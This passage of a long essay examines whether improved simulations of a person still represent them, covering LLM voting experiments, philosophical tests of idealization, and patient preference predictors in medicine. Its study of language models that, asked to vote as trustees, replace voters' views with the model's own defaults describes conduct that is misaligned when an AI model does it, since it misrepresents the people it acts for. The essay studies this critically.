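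The votes on individual policies show what this did to differences between voters. If a share p of the votes are yes, the variation among them is p(1 − p), which ranges from zero when all the votes are the same to 0.25 when they split evenly. These are GPT-4o's votes on six of the contested policies.

| Policy | Delegate support | Trustee support | Delegate p(1 − p) | Trustee p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
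| More immigration | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.224 | 0.020 |
| Universal healthcare | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Pension for everyone over 65 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.221 | 0 |
| Higher minimum wage | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.228 | 0.048 |
| Stricter abortion rules | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.250 | 0.224 |
| Longer sentences for violent crime | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.242 | 0.248 |

The variation falls by 91% on immigration and disappears on healthcare and pensions, where replacing Margaret's biography with any of the other 99 would give the same vote. The model may still write a paragraph about her grandchildren, but nothing in the biography affects its answer any more. Votes on abortion and prison sentences remain divided, although the shares alone don't show whether the same people are on each side.

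Across all ten contested policies, the average variation falls by 72%, from 0.227 to 0.064. With the reversed wordings, it falls by only 29%, from 0.222 to 0.156. One reason seems to be that the trustee method tends to favour any proposal. This is clearest with GPT-4o mini, whose trustee votes supported higher tariffs for 97% of voters and low tariffs for 100%. Across both wordings, GPT-4o's variation falls by about half, which is a better estimate of the effect than the larger figures in the table.

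The loss is greatest for people whose views differ most from the model's. Averaged over the four models, votes cast on behalf of Republicans on contested policies matched the model default 19% of the time under the delegate instruction and 62% under the trustee instruction. For Democrats the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The gap between the parties therefore shrank from 73 points to 24. For people earning under $50,000, the figure rose from 54% to 76%, compared with a rise from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

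A simulation can be right to give everyone the same answer. If a hundred people want a diamond, they should all get the box that contains it, whatever else they believe. It is useful to know whether a simulation's answer still depends on the person, but if it no longer does, we also need to know why.

### Better information or the model's own view

One possible reason is that the trustee method uses information that the voters lack or ignore. On policies where experts agree, it usually moved votes closer to the experts' position. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican votes agreed with the experts 87% of the time, up from 68%. The method also sometimes moved votes away from the model's default. Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage by default, but the share of its votes supporting one rose from 64% as a delegate to 72% as a trustee.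 The model may have been counting the likely benefit of a higher wage to low-paid workers.

However, the models' defaults also agree with the experts on nearly all of these policies. Better information and the model's defaults would therefore produce the same change, so either could have caused the improvement.

The question of longer prison sentences is more revealing because the models' defaults differ. As delegates, the four models supported longer sentences for 40% to 55% of the voters. As trustees, they ranged from 21% with Claude Sonnet to 91% with GPT-4o mini, the only one that favoured longer sentences by default. The models used the same hundred biographies in both roles, so if they were mainly drawing on facts about what would benefit each voter, we would expect their answers to be closer together as trustees than as delegates. GPT-4o mini's tendency to say yes explains part of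 the spread, since it also supported shorter sentences for 59% of the voters, but the other three models still differed by 25 points.

The size of the changes is suspicious too. Over both wordings of the ten contested policies, switching from delegate to trustee moved GPT-4o's votes by an average of 24 points. In Althaus's estimates, full information moved opinion by an average of 6.5 points. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different questions and decades, and a trustee may have reasons to depart from a voter's informed opinion. Still, a change almost four times as large is hard to attribute to information alone. Both explanations are probably partly right, with the model's own view accounting for most of the change on contested policies.

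The experiment can't settle the matter because its voters are fictional, so nobody can ask Margaret how she would have voted or find out in twenty years whether the pension did her good. Better models can't fix this by themselves. The larger models in the study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, generally showed bigger differences between delegate and trustee votes than the smaller ones did.

Serving someone's long-term interests is only a stand-in for working out what they would conclude on reflection. Margaret could study pensions for a year, accept that a pension would make her better off, and remain opposed because she thinks families should provide for their own. The trustee formula cannot reach that result. It would do even worse with Ana's question. Helping fawns would barely affect her money, relationships or career, so both outcomes would score about 50 for her, and a difference of a point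 or two would determine whether the formula counted her as supporting remaking nature.

### Learning from recorded deliberations

Neither the regression nor the trustee experiment follows anyone through reflection. For whole populations, forecasting where opinion is heading is a rough substitute. Society in Silico's *Simulating Values* reports that GPT-4o predicted American survey answers in 2024 with an average error of 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for extending past trends in a straight line. However, the model did not predict a fall in acceptance of same-sex relations from 72% to 55%.

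In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggests recording people as they deliberate about questions of value and training a language model on the recordings. The model would then simulate deliberations on a scale that people could never manage. He describes this in the subtitle as building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's goal.

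Leike begins by pointing out that AI systems already have to take positions on values, for example when someone asks for a racist joke or wants to know about abortion. Later systems may help decide which scientific research to pursue, or which drugs are safe enough to approve. He thinks people could build his proposal in the medium term, and that it would greatly improve on how AI systems get their values now. He also says researchers in other disciplines have important things to contribute.

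The proposal would supply evidence that the other methods lack. A regression compares Ana with people who already know more, whereas recordings could show someone rather like her listening to an ecologist, objecting, and withdrawing half of the objection the next morning. A model trained on many such exchanges would have a better chance of learning which arguments persuade which people. It could also learn when people aren't persuaded, which matters just as much for someone with Ana's views about interference.

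Whether the model would learn this depends on the recordings. A few days of discussion are weak evidence of what a year of thought would do, and even weaker evidence of the effect of much greater reasoning ability. The organisers also choose the experts, the reading and the length of the discussion, and these choices would influence every deliberation simulated by a model trained on the results. A model can also learn how such discussions usually end without learning how each participant reaches a conclusion.

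The simulated debates about South Korea's nuclear reactors ended with majorities on the opposite side from the real citizens, which is a reason to be cautious about simulating deliberation with ordinary models. They don't fairly test Leike's idea, though, because nobody had trained those models on recordings of people deliberating. A fairer test would train a model on recordings of some groups, simulate other recorded groups from what their members said at the start, and compare each person's simulated final opinion with their real one. Rerunning each simulation with different participants would then show whether the verdict still depended on who took part.

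## Tests for when an improved simulation stops representing the person

Suppose a model trained on recorded deliberations could predict what Ana would think after a week of discussion. Its builder could extend the simulation to a year of thought, then a century, then a century with a much better brain. At some point the opinion would stop being Ana's, and the builder would need a way to tell when.

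Philosophers and AI researchers have used at least eight tests that bear on whether an improved simulation still represents the person. Nearly all of them confirm that Fred wants the box with the diamond in it, but they give conflicting results in harder cases. One such case is whether Ana is represented by her simulation's conclusion, after a simulated year, that people have a duty to help wild animals wherever they can do so safely.

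### Whether the person could follow the explanation

One test is whether the person would agree with the simulation's conclusion once someone explained it. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard the conclusion would be to explain to the person and how firm the steps leading to it were. The person's actual decision is at "ground zero". A conclusion is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it after an explanation, and at medium distance if they would need long education and argument before finding it obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

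Box B is at short distance from Fred. Galaxy Joe's patterns of light are at long distance from the original Joe, who understands little of the comparison with abstract jazz. Ana's duty to help is probably at medium distance, because she would need to learn how fawns die and then compare that with what she believed as a nurse.

Yudkowsky argues that people helping their friends should keep to the short distance, going no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that decision. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children, and thinks a powerful AI would need different precautions.

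He also calls his measures ad hoc, and they leave out conclusions that Ana might understand but never accept, however much anyone taught her. Short and medium distance require her to agree eventually, and long distance requires that she not understand. The measured distance also depends on who does the explaining, since a gifted speaker could persuade her of almost anything. And at medium distance, the education has already changed her by the time she finds the wish obvious.

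Two other measures concern whether there is a single conclusion to explain. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Someone might have a 30% probability of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on chance, unknown facts or calculations nobody could finish. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself. A person is muddled about the banana if they wouldn't want it once they had it but would complain indignantly if they didn't get it.

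A conclusion can be easy to explain and still have a large spread. Suppose 55 of 100 simulated years led Ana to support helping and 45 led her to oppose it. She might follow the reasoning in every one of them, but a builder who reported either "yes" or "no" would misrepresent her. The accurate report is that she could go either way. If she would resent a managed forest as meddling and an unmanaged one as cruelty, the builder should report that she is muddled.

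### The person's approval, before and after

People usually authorize a representative in advance, for instance by giving a relative power of attorney. Under a test based on this idea, a conclusion represents Ana if she, as she is now, accepts the procedure that produces it. Yudkowsky similarly asks for an extrapolation that proceeds as people wish it to.

As a nurse, Ana knows that a patient's consent to an operation counts for little if the patient has no idea what it involves. She can consent to a year of reading and argument, because she has studied before and knows roughly what it does to a person. Fred can consent to someone looking inside the boxes. Joe's consent to having a brain the size of a galaxy would count for little, because he wouldn't understand what he was agreeing to.

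People can also accept bad procedures. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith mentions people who would lock in their beliefs and values early and never become well informed, and people who would happily look at a pattern of whirling pixels that could reprogram them. If a procedure's result represents them just because they accepted the procedure, then nobody, including their later selves, can say they chose badly.

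Someone might also accept a method for balancing principles against intuitions, but then blame the method when they learn that it would make them give up something they cherish. Carlsmith thinks this can be reasonable. If Ana hears that her year of study would convince her that she has a duty to help wild animals, she may decide that the reading list was biased. But if she can reject every procedure whose result she dislikes, no simulation can correct her.

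Asking for approval afterwards avoids this difficulty, since the improved Ana knows where the procedure led. On this test, a conclusion represents Ana if the self who reaches it approves of how she got there. Carlsmith finds the test far too easy to pass, since people judge a procedure by the values it has given them. Galaxy Joe passes, and so could someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips, who could look back on the brainwashing as the moment they learned what matters.

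Disapproval is stronger evidence than approval. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 95% of people whose judgment has really improved approve of the change, as do 90% of people whose judgment has been damaged. If the two outcomes were equally likely to begin with, approval raises the chance of a real improvement only from 50% to 51%, while disapproval raises the chance of damage from 50% to 67%. It would therefore be a serious warning if the improved Ana wished that nobody had improved her.

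A reader's comment on the forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates how easily someone can be satisfied with a change after it is made. The reader imagines humans designing a utopia for dogs by removing their sense of rank, making them more intelligent and teaching them subtler pleasures. The reader says that a dog actually wants to be top dog and gorge on raw meat forever, but that the dogs probably wouldn't complain about the utopia once they were in it. Another reader warns against treating "would not complain afterwards" as "would willingly choose".

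### Approving one step at a time

A compromise is to improve the person in small steps and have each version approve the next. The actual Ana approves an Ana who has read for a day, that Ana approves the next one, and so on. A conclusion represents her if an unbroken chain of approvals leads to it.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on how to get AI systems to reveal what they know, describes a chain of this kind as a possible goal for a powerful AI. It works roughly as follows:

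1. The AI considers many possible futures and honestly answers a person's questions about what happens to people in them.
2. The person picks a favourite among the people they could delegate to, usually a version of themselves from the near future.
3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would pick, then whom the next delegate would pick, and continues for a very long time.
4. The AI judges actions by how much the last delegate would like them.

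Each choice is local, so the person might prefer a future self who got dinner tomorrow to one who missed it, without working out where either would lead in the long run. Later delegates understand more, so they can judge things the first person couldn't. The report presents the scheme as an illustration and doesn't insist that it is precise or even desirable.

Many small steps can still lead almost anywhere. Suppose each version of Ana accepts a successor whose view on helping wild animals is within half a point of her own on a seven-point scale. The actual Ana is at 2, so ten steps can take her to 7, although the actual Ana would reject the version at the end. Similarly, a series of slightly larger Joes could connect Joe to galaxy Joe, each approving of the next.

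*Eliciting latent knowledge* acknowledges that small errors could add up until the process goes badly wrong. It answers that people already live with this risk. Every day they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same kind of handoff from one day's self to the next. They can also be as cautious within the scheme as in ordinary life.

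This reply is fair for short chains. But the real Ana may have twenty years left, or about 7,300 days, while a simulation could run for a million days. If each day carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of an irreversible wrong turn, she would have about a 7% chance of taking one in twenty years and would almost certainly take one in a million days. The reply is also about whether the risk is acceptable, which is separate from whether the last delegate speaks for the first.

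The builder could also ask the actual Ana to approve every stage. That would prevent the drift, but the chain would end once she could no longer follow the explanation. A reader of *On the limits of idealized values* who likes "baby steps" also expects them to be useful only for a while. The early steps fix whatever is most obviously wrong. After that, people have to decide which kinds of idealization are best, and even the simplest steps can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith agrees that deferring to a chain like this over one's present self is reasonable.

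### Whether the conclusion can move the person

A person can approve of a procedure and still be unmoved by its conclusion. Railton's idea that a person's good must be able to engage them, at least if they are rational and aware, suggests testing the conclusion itself. Philosophers call this requirement resonance. Rosati's version refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", which Norlin describes as being free of emotional distress and knowing the available information. A conclusion passes if the person would find it at least somewhat compelling in those conditions, or would care that their better-informed self had reached it.

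The test requires neither agreement nor understanding. A calm Ana who knows how fawns die might still say no, but feel drawn to the other answer. And people can love a piece of music that nobody can explain to them. Joe might have looked at the patterns of light and found them beautiful, but he didn't, and he started to lean towards the puppies.

Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, makes the requirement more precise by distinguishing the good that someone already has from the good they could have later. In one example, Samia writes for a newspaper only for the money. Writing gives her no pleasure, leaves her depressed and seems worthless to her. Hawkins finds it very hard to believe that writing is good for Samia in itself. On this view, something is good for a person at a given time only if they respond to it positively then, or would if they knew about it and everything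 else stayed the same.

Possible goods don't have to meet this condition. Maria finds her first years of writing excruciating, but she has the talent to become an excellent writer and would thrive as one, so Hawkins thinks it is good for her to continue. If Ana would come to love a world of carefully tended forests, tending them might similarly be good for her. But an adviser who told Maria to carry on when she wanted to quit could be right about what is good for her without speaking for her. Hawkins also points out that someone could get what her informed self wanted for her and never see any value in it.

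Sarch (2010) argues that we shouldn't believe that a person's good depends on what the person can care about, and that none of Rosati's five arguments for this view succeeds. Even if that is right, what benefits a person is a separate question from what represents them. Knowledge might make a life better even for someone who could never care about it, but a simulation that demanded more knowledge in that person's name would still misrepresent them.

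The test is hardest to accept where people's morals need to improve. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to reveal which of today's normal practices will horrify later generations, and his candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A slaveholder in 1800 might have been calm, well informed for his time and unmoved by the case for abolition. An improved version of him who condemned slavery would have been right, but it is much less clear that this version would have represented him.

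### How much of the person is left

Perhaps the improved self can speak for the person as long as enough of the person survives in them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit analysed survival in terms of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an earlier experience, acting on an earlier intention or still having an earlier belief or desire. Connectedness is the degree to which two selves have these direct connections. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so two selves can be continuous even if they have almost no direct connections.

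The difference between connectedness and continuity matters for a much-improved simulation. If each round of improvement preserves 90% of the connections, 35% remain after ten rounds and about 0.5% after fifty. Yet each self is strongly connected to the one before it, so continuity is unbroken. As a test, continuity is therefore as permissive as a chain of approvals, and would let a god represent an ant. Connectedness sets a gradual limit. Fred keeps nearly all his connections when he learns where the diamond is, Ana keeps most of hers over a year, and galaxy Joe has very few left in proportion to everything else in his mind.

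Counting connections also gives them all equal weight. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that knowledge changes people's final goals as well as their plans. A forager who wanted to hunt better and feed his tribe might learn so much that he came to want to end poverty in a distant country. He could still remember every hunt. If a stroke wiped out Ana's memories of the ward but left her conviction that suffering calls for help, she would represent the old Ana better on questions about wild animals than someone with all her memories and none of her convictions. It matters most that the values bearing on the question survive, but a builder who could list those values would hardly need the test.

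### Whether someone else would get the same answer

If improvement turns everyone into the same adviser, the conclusion no longer depends on who was simulated. This suggests that builders can test whether a conclusion represents Ana by improving a simulation of someone else in the same way. The conclusion represents her only if the other simulation would reach a different one. This test draws more on experiments than on philosophy, especially on the trustee votes that the invented voters' biographies no longer affected.

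In this simple form, the test wrongly rejects true agreement, as when everyone who wants the diamond chooses box B.

A better version of the test changes what the person cares about and keeps everything else the same. If Fred wanted an empty box to keep his tools in, a good simulation of him would choose box A. A builder could edit Ana's record so that she cared only about untouched nature, then run the year again. If the edited Ana also concluded that people should help wild animals, her values presumably had no influence on the original answer. The same test for galaxy Joe would start from a Joe who loved silence and darkness. If that Joe also recommended patterns of light, the patterns would come from the enlargement and not from him.

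A legitimate conclusion could fail even this version in one way. Yudkowsky allows for a chain of moral reasoning so evident that any human who listened with an open mind would have to accept it. He doesn't expect to find one, but if it existed, every extrapolation should reach its conclusion, whatever values it started from. That conclusion would be right for Ana but have nothing to do with her in particular. Nobody would need a simulation of Ana to find it, and the best way to check it would be to present the reasoning to actual people.

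### Whether different routes agree

The last test compares different ways the same person could reflect. A conclusion represents Ana if she would reach it through nearly all the acceptable ways of reflecting, regardless of what she reads first or who she meets.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* uses this idea as a defence against manipulation. Suppose you watch a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to make you love paperclips. Five years later you decide to devote your life to making them, and nothing in your thinking over those years looks wrong to you. But beforehand you had no strong preference about which advertisement you saw, and almost all the copies of you who would have seen different ones think that a life of making paperclips is a bad idea. You can therefore discount the copy who disagrees, even if you never discover how the advertisement worked.

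The majority can be wrong. The report gives an example in which people reason well only in air of a certain composition, and most other mixtures slowly drive them mad without anyone noticing. Across all the possible mixtures, the mad copies would outnumber the sane ones, and the sane ones would look like victims of manipulation. The report proposes trusting the average by default but letting an argument override it, such as the argument that one situation is closest to the conditions humans are used to. This is sensible, but someone then has to judge which conditions are good for thinking before counting the copies.

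Carlsmith raises a worse possibility, in which a wrong idea takes over every version of Joe on the way to full information, whatever precautions he takes. The routes would then all agree on a mistake. Carlsmith also denies that agreement would oblige anyone to accept the result. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to treat that self as an authority.

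Agreement between routes is more informative when a builder also compares people. Suppose three simulators each run many different years of reflection for Ana and for Ben. These invented figures show the share of runs that end in favour of helping wild animals.

| | Ana | Ben | What the answer seems to depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 95% | 10% | The person |
| Simulator 2 | 95% | 95% | A reason they share, or the simulator's own view |
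| Simulator 3 | 50% | 50% | The route |

Only the first simulator clearly gives us information about Ana. The second resembles the trustee votes and the simulated Korean debates, and Ana's runs alone would make it look better than it is. Editing what Ana and Ben care about would help show which of the two explanations is correct.

### A novel that makes people selfish

The advertisement for paperclips is an easy case, because hardly anyone thinks paperclips deserve a lifetime's devotion. A harder case is Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists without falsehoods or logical errors. You consider yourself an altruist, and you learn to your dismay that the novel would convert you too. It looks like brainwashing to you now, but if you read it, you will think it showed you a more compelling vision of life.

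Suppose the novel is on the reading list for Ana's simulated year, and she ends the year thinking that dying fawns are no concern of hers. This change would pass most of the tests. She can follow an explanation of egoism, she has always approved of reading, and she is delighted with the result. After each chapter she is happy to go on to the next, and she keeps all her memories. The novel would convert Ben too, which is suspicious, but a sound proof would also convert them both. The change might fail the resonance test if a calm Ana who knew the arguments for egoism felt no attraction to them.

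Comparing routes is less helpful here than it was with the advertisement. You could have seen any of a thousand advertisements, and only one led to paperclips. But a fully informed Ana has read every book, so every route to full information includes the novel. To make the comparison, the builder would have to include some Anas who never read it, and decide that they are at least as good a guide to her values as the one who did.

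One proposed sign of manipulation, which Carlsmith discusses, is that the method would work for any message. If a pattern of pixels could convince you of anything, it is a poor reason to believe what it convinces you of. But the novel passes this test because its effect depends on its content, and some innocent influences fail it. For example, people who love their home town would have loved a different one if they had grown up there.

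Another sign is that someone chose the influence for its effect. According to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, subtle manipulation is rare unless someone selects their actions very carefully. Careful selection distinguishes the marketer's advertisement from a chance remark, but teachers also choose material because it changes minds, and an ecologist who shows Ana the film of the fawn may hope it changes hers. The difference might be that an honest ecologist would choose another film on learning that fawns rarely starve, whereas the marketer would promote paperclips whatever the facts were. This test works for influences that carry information, but it is harder to apply to the novel because it is unclear what discovery should make an honest egoist withdraw it.

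Whether learning something counts as an insight can also depend on what the learner cared about. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of someone who would naturally cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but who studies game theory and starts to betray people. In this dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The post asks whether the theory helped him to achieve his goal or deleted one of his goals. A reader replies that game theory could only have either shown him a better way to get what he already wanted or confused him. The lesson corrected a mistake if he had cooperated just to do well for himself, but he lost a goal if he had valued keeping faith with the other player. An observer who saw only his choices couldn't tell which had happened.

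Carlsmith's machine that produces bliss is similar. People who spend time in it come to regard that time as the highest good, because it rewards their brains so strongly. This reward is no different in kind from the pleasure of travel or romantic love, and nobody thinks that people who learn to value love through its pleasure have been tricked. To dismiss this change as addiction, or to call the machine or the novel a distortion, we need a standard for which influences should count.

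### Three ways to justify a procedure

Such a standard could be independent of the person's attitudes, or it could come from the person's current attitudes or those of an idealized version of the person. Carlsmith considers all three options and finds problems with each.

Full information is the most plausible standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Its main attraction is that no fact is overlooked, but Carlsmith wonders whether we should force the whole truth on the idealized version of someone who has little interest in it and would rather stop inquiring.

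The simulation also needs rules for using information, such as how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition, and whether Ana should decide when calm or when emotional. One suggestion is to borrow the rules that work in physics and mathematics, where people can check their answers. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics because the truth there is often simple. If there is no independent truth about value, that reason doesn't apply there, and whoever chooses the rules is making their own value judgment.

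The builder could instead ask the actual Ana which rules she accepts, and whether the novel belongs on the list. This makes the procedure hers, but her views may conflict. She may think that people should face challenging books and also that some books corrupt their readers. Idealization was supposed to settle conflicts like this one, and it can't if she has to settle them first. It is also unclear why her opinions about procedures should overrule her other opinions. If she values both consistency and untouched nature, a procedure built around consistency could eliminate her concern for nature, even though consistency is only one of her many values.

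The remaining option is to ask which procedure an idealized Ana would choose, but that already requires a procedure for idealizing her. Asking Ana's parliament of selves to choose its own voting rules is circular in the same way. If a procedure can be justified by the people it produces, the novel's readers can vouch for the novel, and if it needs an outside check, that check needs checking too. He imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years on each step before they approve it. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of supervisors.

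A chain of small approvals combines the last two options, since it starts with the person's actual attitudes and gradually replaces them with improved ones. Someone still has to choose the size of the steps, the order of the books and when to stop. Carlsmith concludes that people can't discover all of this about themselves and have to decide some of it. If Ana decides before anyone runs the simulation whether to read the novel, her decision becomes part of what the simulation represents, but if the builder decides for her, the result is partly the builder's.

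### Which tests a simulation has to pass

The tests give different verdicts even on the three familiar cases.

| Test | Fred and box B | Ana's duty to help | Galaxy Joe's patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Passes | Passes after long teaching | Fails |
| Acceptance beforehand | Passes | Passes if she agrees to the year | Doubtful, since he can't tell what he would be accepting |
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Almost certainly passes | Passes |
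| Approval step by step | Passes | Probably passes | Could pass |
| Resonance | Passes | Passes if she feels some pull | Fails |
| Continuity | Nearly every link remains | Most links remain | The chain may hold, but few direct links remain |
| Dependence on the person | Passes if we vary what he wants | Unknown without further runs | Unknown |
| Agreement between routes | Passes | Unknown without further runs | Unknown |

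In the version that edits the person's values, the conclusion must depend on what the person cares about. A conclusion that Ana would have reached whatever she valued may be true, but it doesn't represent her in particular. The conclusion must also be connected to the Ana who exists now, either because it can move her in ordinary good conditions or because she accepts the procedure behind it with a fair idea of what it involves. Galaxy Joe has neither connection to Joe, so by this standard he no longer represents him. Finally, the improved self must not disown the process. This test is very easy to pass, but a simulation that fails it has clearly gone wrong.

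Distance, connectedness and agreement between routes affect how confidently we can say a simulation represents someone, but they are matters of degree with no natural cut-off. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but isn't much more intelligent than he is. He trusts this ghost a great deal, partly because he feels he knows what he is dealing with. When he imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its mind and founding a civilization, he defers to it readily at first, then less and less as it becomes stranger. He doesn't identify a moment at which it stops being a guide to what he values.

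Step-by-step approval belongs in neither group. It is a sensible way to produce an improved simulation because it catches obvious mistakes early, but the number of steps makes it a poor test of the result.

The tests also differ in how well a builder can apply them today. The real Ana can say whether she accepts a year of study, whether she follows an explanation and whether the conclusion appeals to her at all. Only simulated Anas could give approval afterwards or at each step, and a language model may approve of its own earlier output for reasons unrelated to her, as the Korean study suggested. Testing for dependence and agreement between routes takes only more runs, and it can expose a bad simulation without relying on the simulation's reports about itself.

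Some of the tests conflict with each other. The more a simulation improves on a person's reasoning, the harder its conclusions are to explain, so a strict limit on distance rules out the improvements that might be most valuable. Requiring resonance can block moral progress, as it would have with the slaveholder. Agreement between one person's routes is reassuring, but the influence that produces it can also lead everyone else's routes to the same conclusions.

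The most awkward conflict would arise if Ana agreed to the year of study, understanding what it involved, and then rejected the result. Her agreement gives her a reason to take the result seriously, and she may be wrong to dismiss it. If she rejects it in a bad mood, or before she has heard the reasons, it may still be what she thinks on the whole. But if she still rejects it after hearing a full explanation and having time to consider it calmly, it is hard to maintain that the simulation represents her rather than someone she could become.

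## Using an idealized simulation to advise, to veto or to decide

A wiser simulation of Ana that no longer represents her might still give her useful advice, which she could ignore. She has more to lose if it can veto her choices, and more still if it can act in her name. How far a builder may idealize her therefore depends partly on how much power the simulation has.

Suppose Ana has inherited a small wood and is about to sign a covenant, a permanent legal agreement that will forbid anyone to manage the wood, whatever happens to the animals in it. In a simulation of her thinking it over for a year, she concludes that signing would be a mistake. The simulation could be used to tell her this, to delay the signing, or to sign a different agreement on her behalf.

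People have the most experience with deciding on someone else's behalf in medicine, where doctors and families regularly do so for patients who can't speak for themselves.

### Deciding as an absent patient would

Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate (usually a close relative) should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if they were able to, and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way.

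A famous early example is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *In re Quinlan* (1976). Karen Quinlan was in a persistent vegetative state and on a respirator, and her father asked for the authority to stop it. The court imagined her miraculously lucid for an interval, aware that her condition was irreversible and that she would soon return to it. It had no doubt that she could then choose to stop the respirator. Since she couldn't choose in reality, her representative could make what the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, calls a "best judgment" about what she would want.

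The test idealizes Karen very little. It imagines her with the lucidity she used to have and only one new fact, that she won't recover. It doesn't give her a year to think, greater intelligence or relief from desires she would rather not have. The court kept her prognosis the same because a Karen who was going to recover would be answering a different question.

It was harder to know what she would say. Friends remembered her saying that she wouldn't want machines to keep her alive, but the court thought those conversations too remote and impersonal to count for much. It was somewhat reassured by its belief that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice in her place. But a prediction based on what most people would choose would be the same for any patient.

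*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies of how well surrogates predict what patients would choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that most such studies use hypothetical scenarios, because an unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's guess. For example, patients say whether they would want a ventilator after a major stroke, and their surrogates separately predict the answer. The review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers.

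The surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* adds that they did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Random guessing would be right half the time on yes-or-no questions, but if 70% of patients refused a treatment, someone who always predicted a refusal would do slightly better than the surrogates without knowing any of the patients.

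Many surrogates may not even be trying to predict the patient's preferences. The same article cites a study of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, in which 78% focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. They were acting as trustees, although under the standard they are supposed to act as delegates.

### A model trained on the patient

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed helping surrogates with a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that would use a large survey to estimate what people of the patient's age, gender and background usually want. Critics objected that this would reveal little about the patient's own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a version that would fine-tune a language model on the individual patient's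 emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and choices in experiments.

They describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The original predictor might predict that most young women in her position would not want it to continue, while the personalized one might predict from S's own writing that she would. The personalized predictor would also estimate how certain she would be and how she would want the decision made, including how much say her family should have.

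Some critics say that respecting a patient's autonomy requires appreciating the patient's reasons, which a machine can't do. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of human surrogates. If a grandfather has said that he doesn't want treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, his family can follow his wish without knowing why he holds it. This is a good reply for situations the grandfather has described, but in a new situation the family would have to know whether he feared pain, dependence or the cost, since each would lead to a different prediction.

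Another objection is that people may care how others work out their preferences. Someone might hate a model inferring their dying wishes from old social media posts. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary and let people choose which material it uses. That protects people who make these choices in time, but a relative may have to give permission for everyone else.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposal faces a dilemma. If S once wrote something relevant about tube feeding, her family and doctors could read it and would learn more from it than from the model, because they could see whether she was joking, whom she was writing to and when. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with what it has learned about other people, possibly in S's own style. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that finds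 relevant passages and shows them word for word, with their date and context.

A guess that sounds like S is a real danger, but much of the useful evidence probably falls between Marchegiani's two cases. S may have left no message about feeding tubes but hundreds about her faith, her independence and her grandmother's last months. Somebody has to combine these, and a search tool leaves that to relatives, who often predict badly. Some patients also have no relatives. It would make sense to show the family the passages first, then the model's prediction and how much that prediction changes when the model doesn't have the passages.

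### How accurate the predictors are

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox doubted that a language model could do this, and warned that it might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. They then helped build a different kind of predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. The highest accuracy was 70.6%.

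All three models, including the one given only demographic facts, predicted better than the participants' partners did. This is encouraging for prediction, but it doesn't show that training a language model on a person's emails would add much.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the proposal by citing the interview study by Park and colleagues, whose simulations reached 85% accuracy. It argues that a predictor this accurate would be much better than most human surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. The raw agreement was 69%, almost the same as the surrogates' 68%, although survey questions and treatment scenarios are too different for a proper comparison.

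The same article changes what the predictor should predict. A critic had asked whether it should aim for the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's values, and Earp and colleagues choose the second. They say that if a morbid fear of needles had kept a patient from agreeing to intravenous drugs, doctors shouldn't withhold the drugs for that reason once she has lost capacity.

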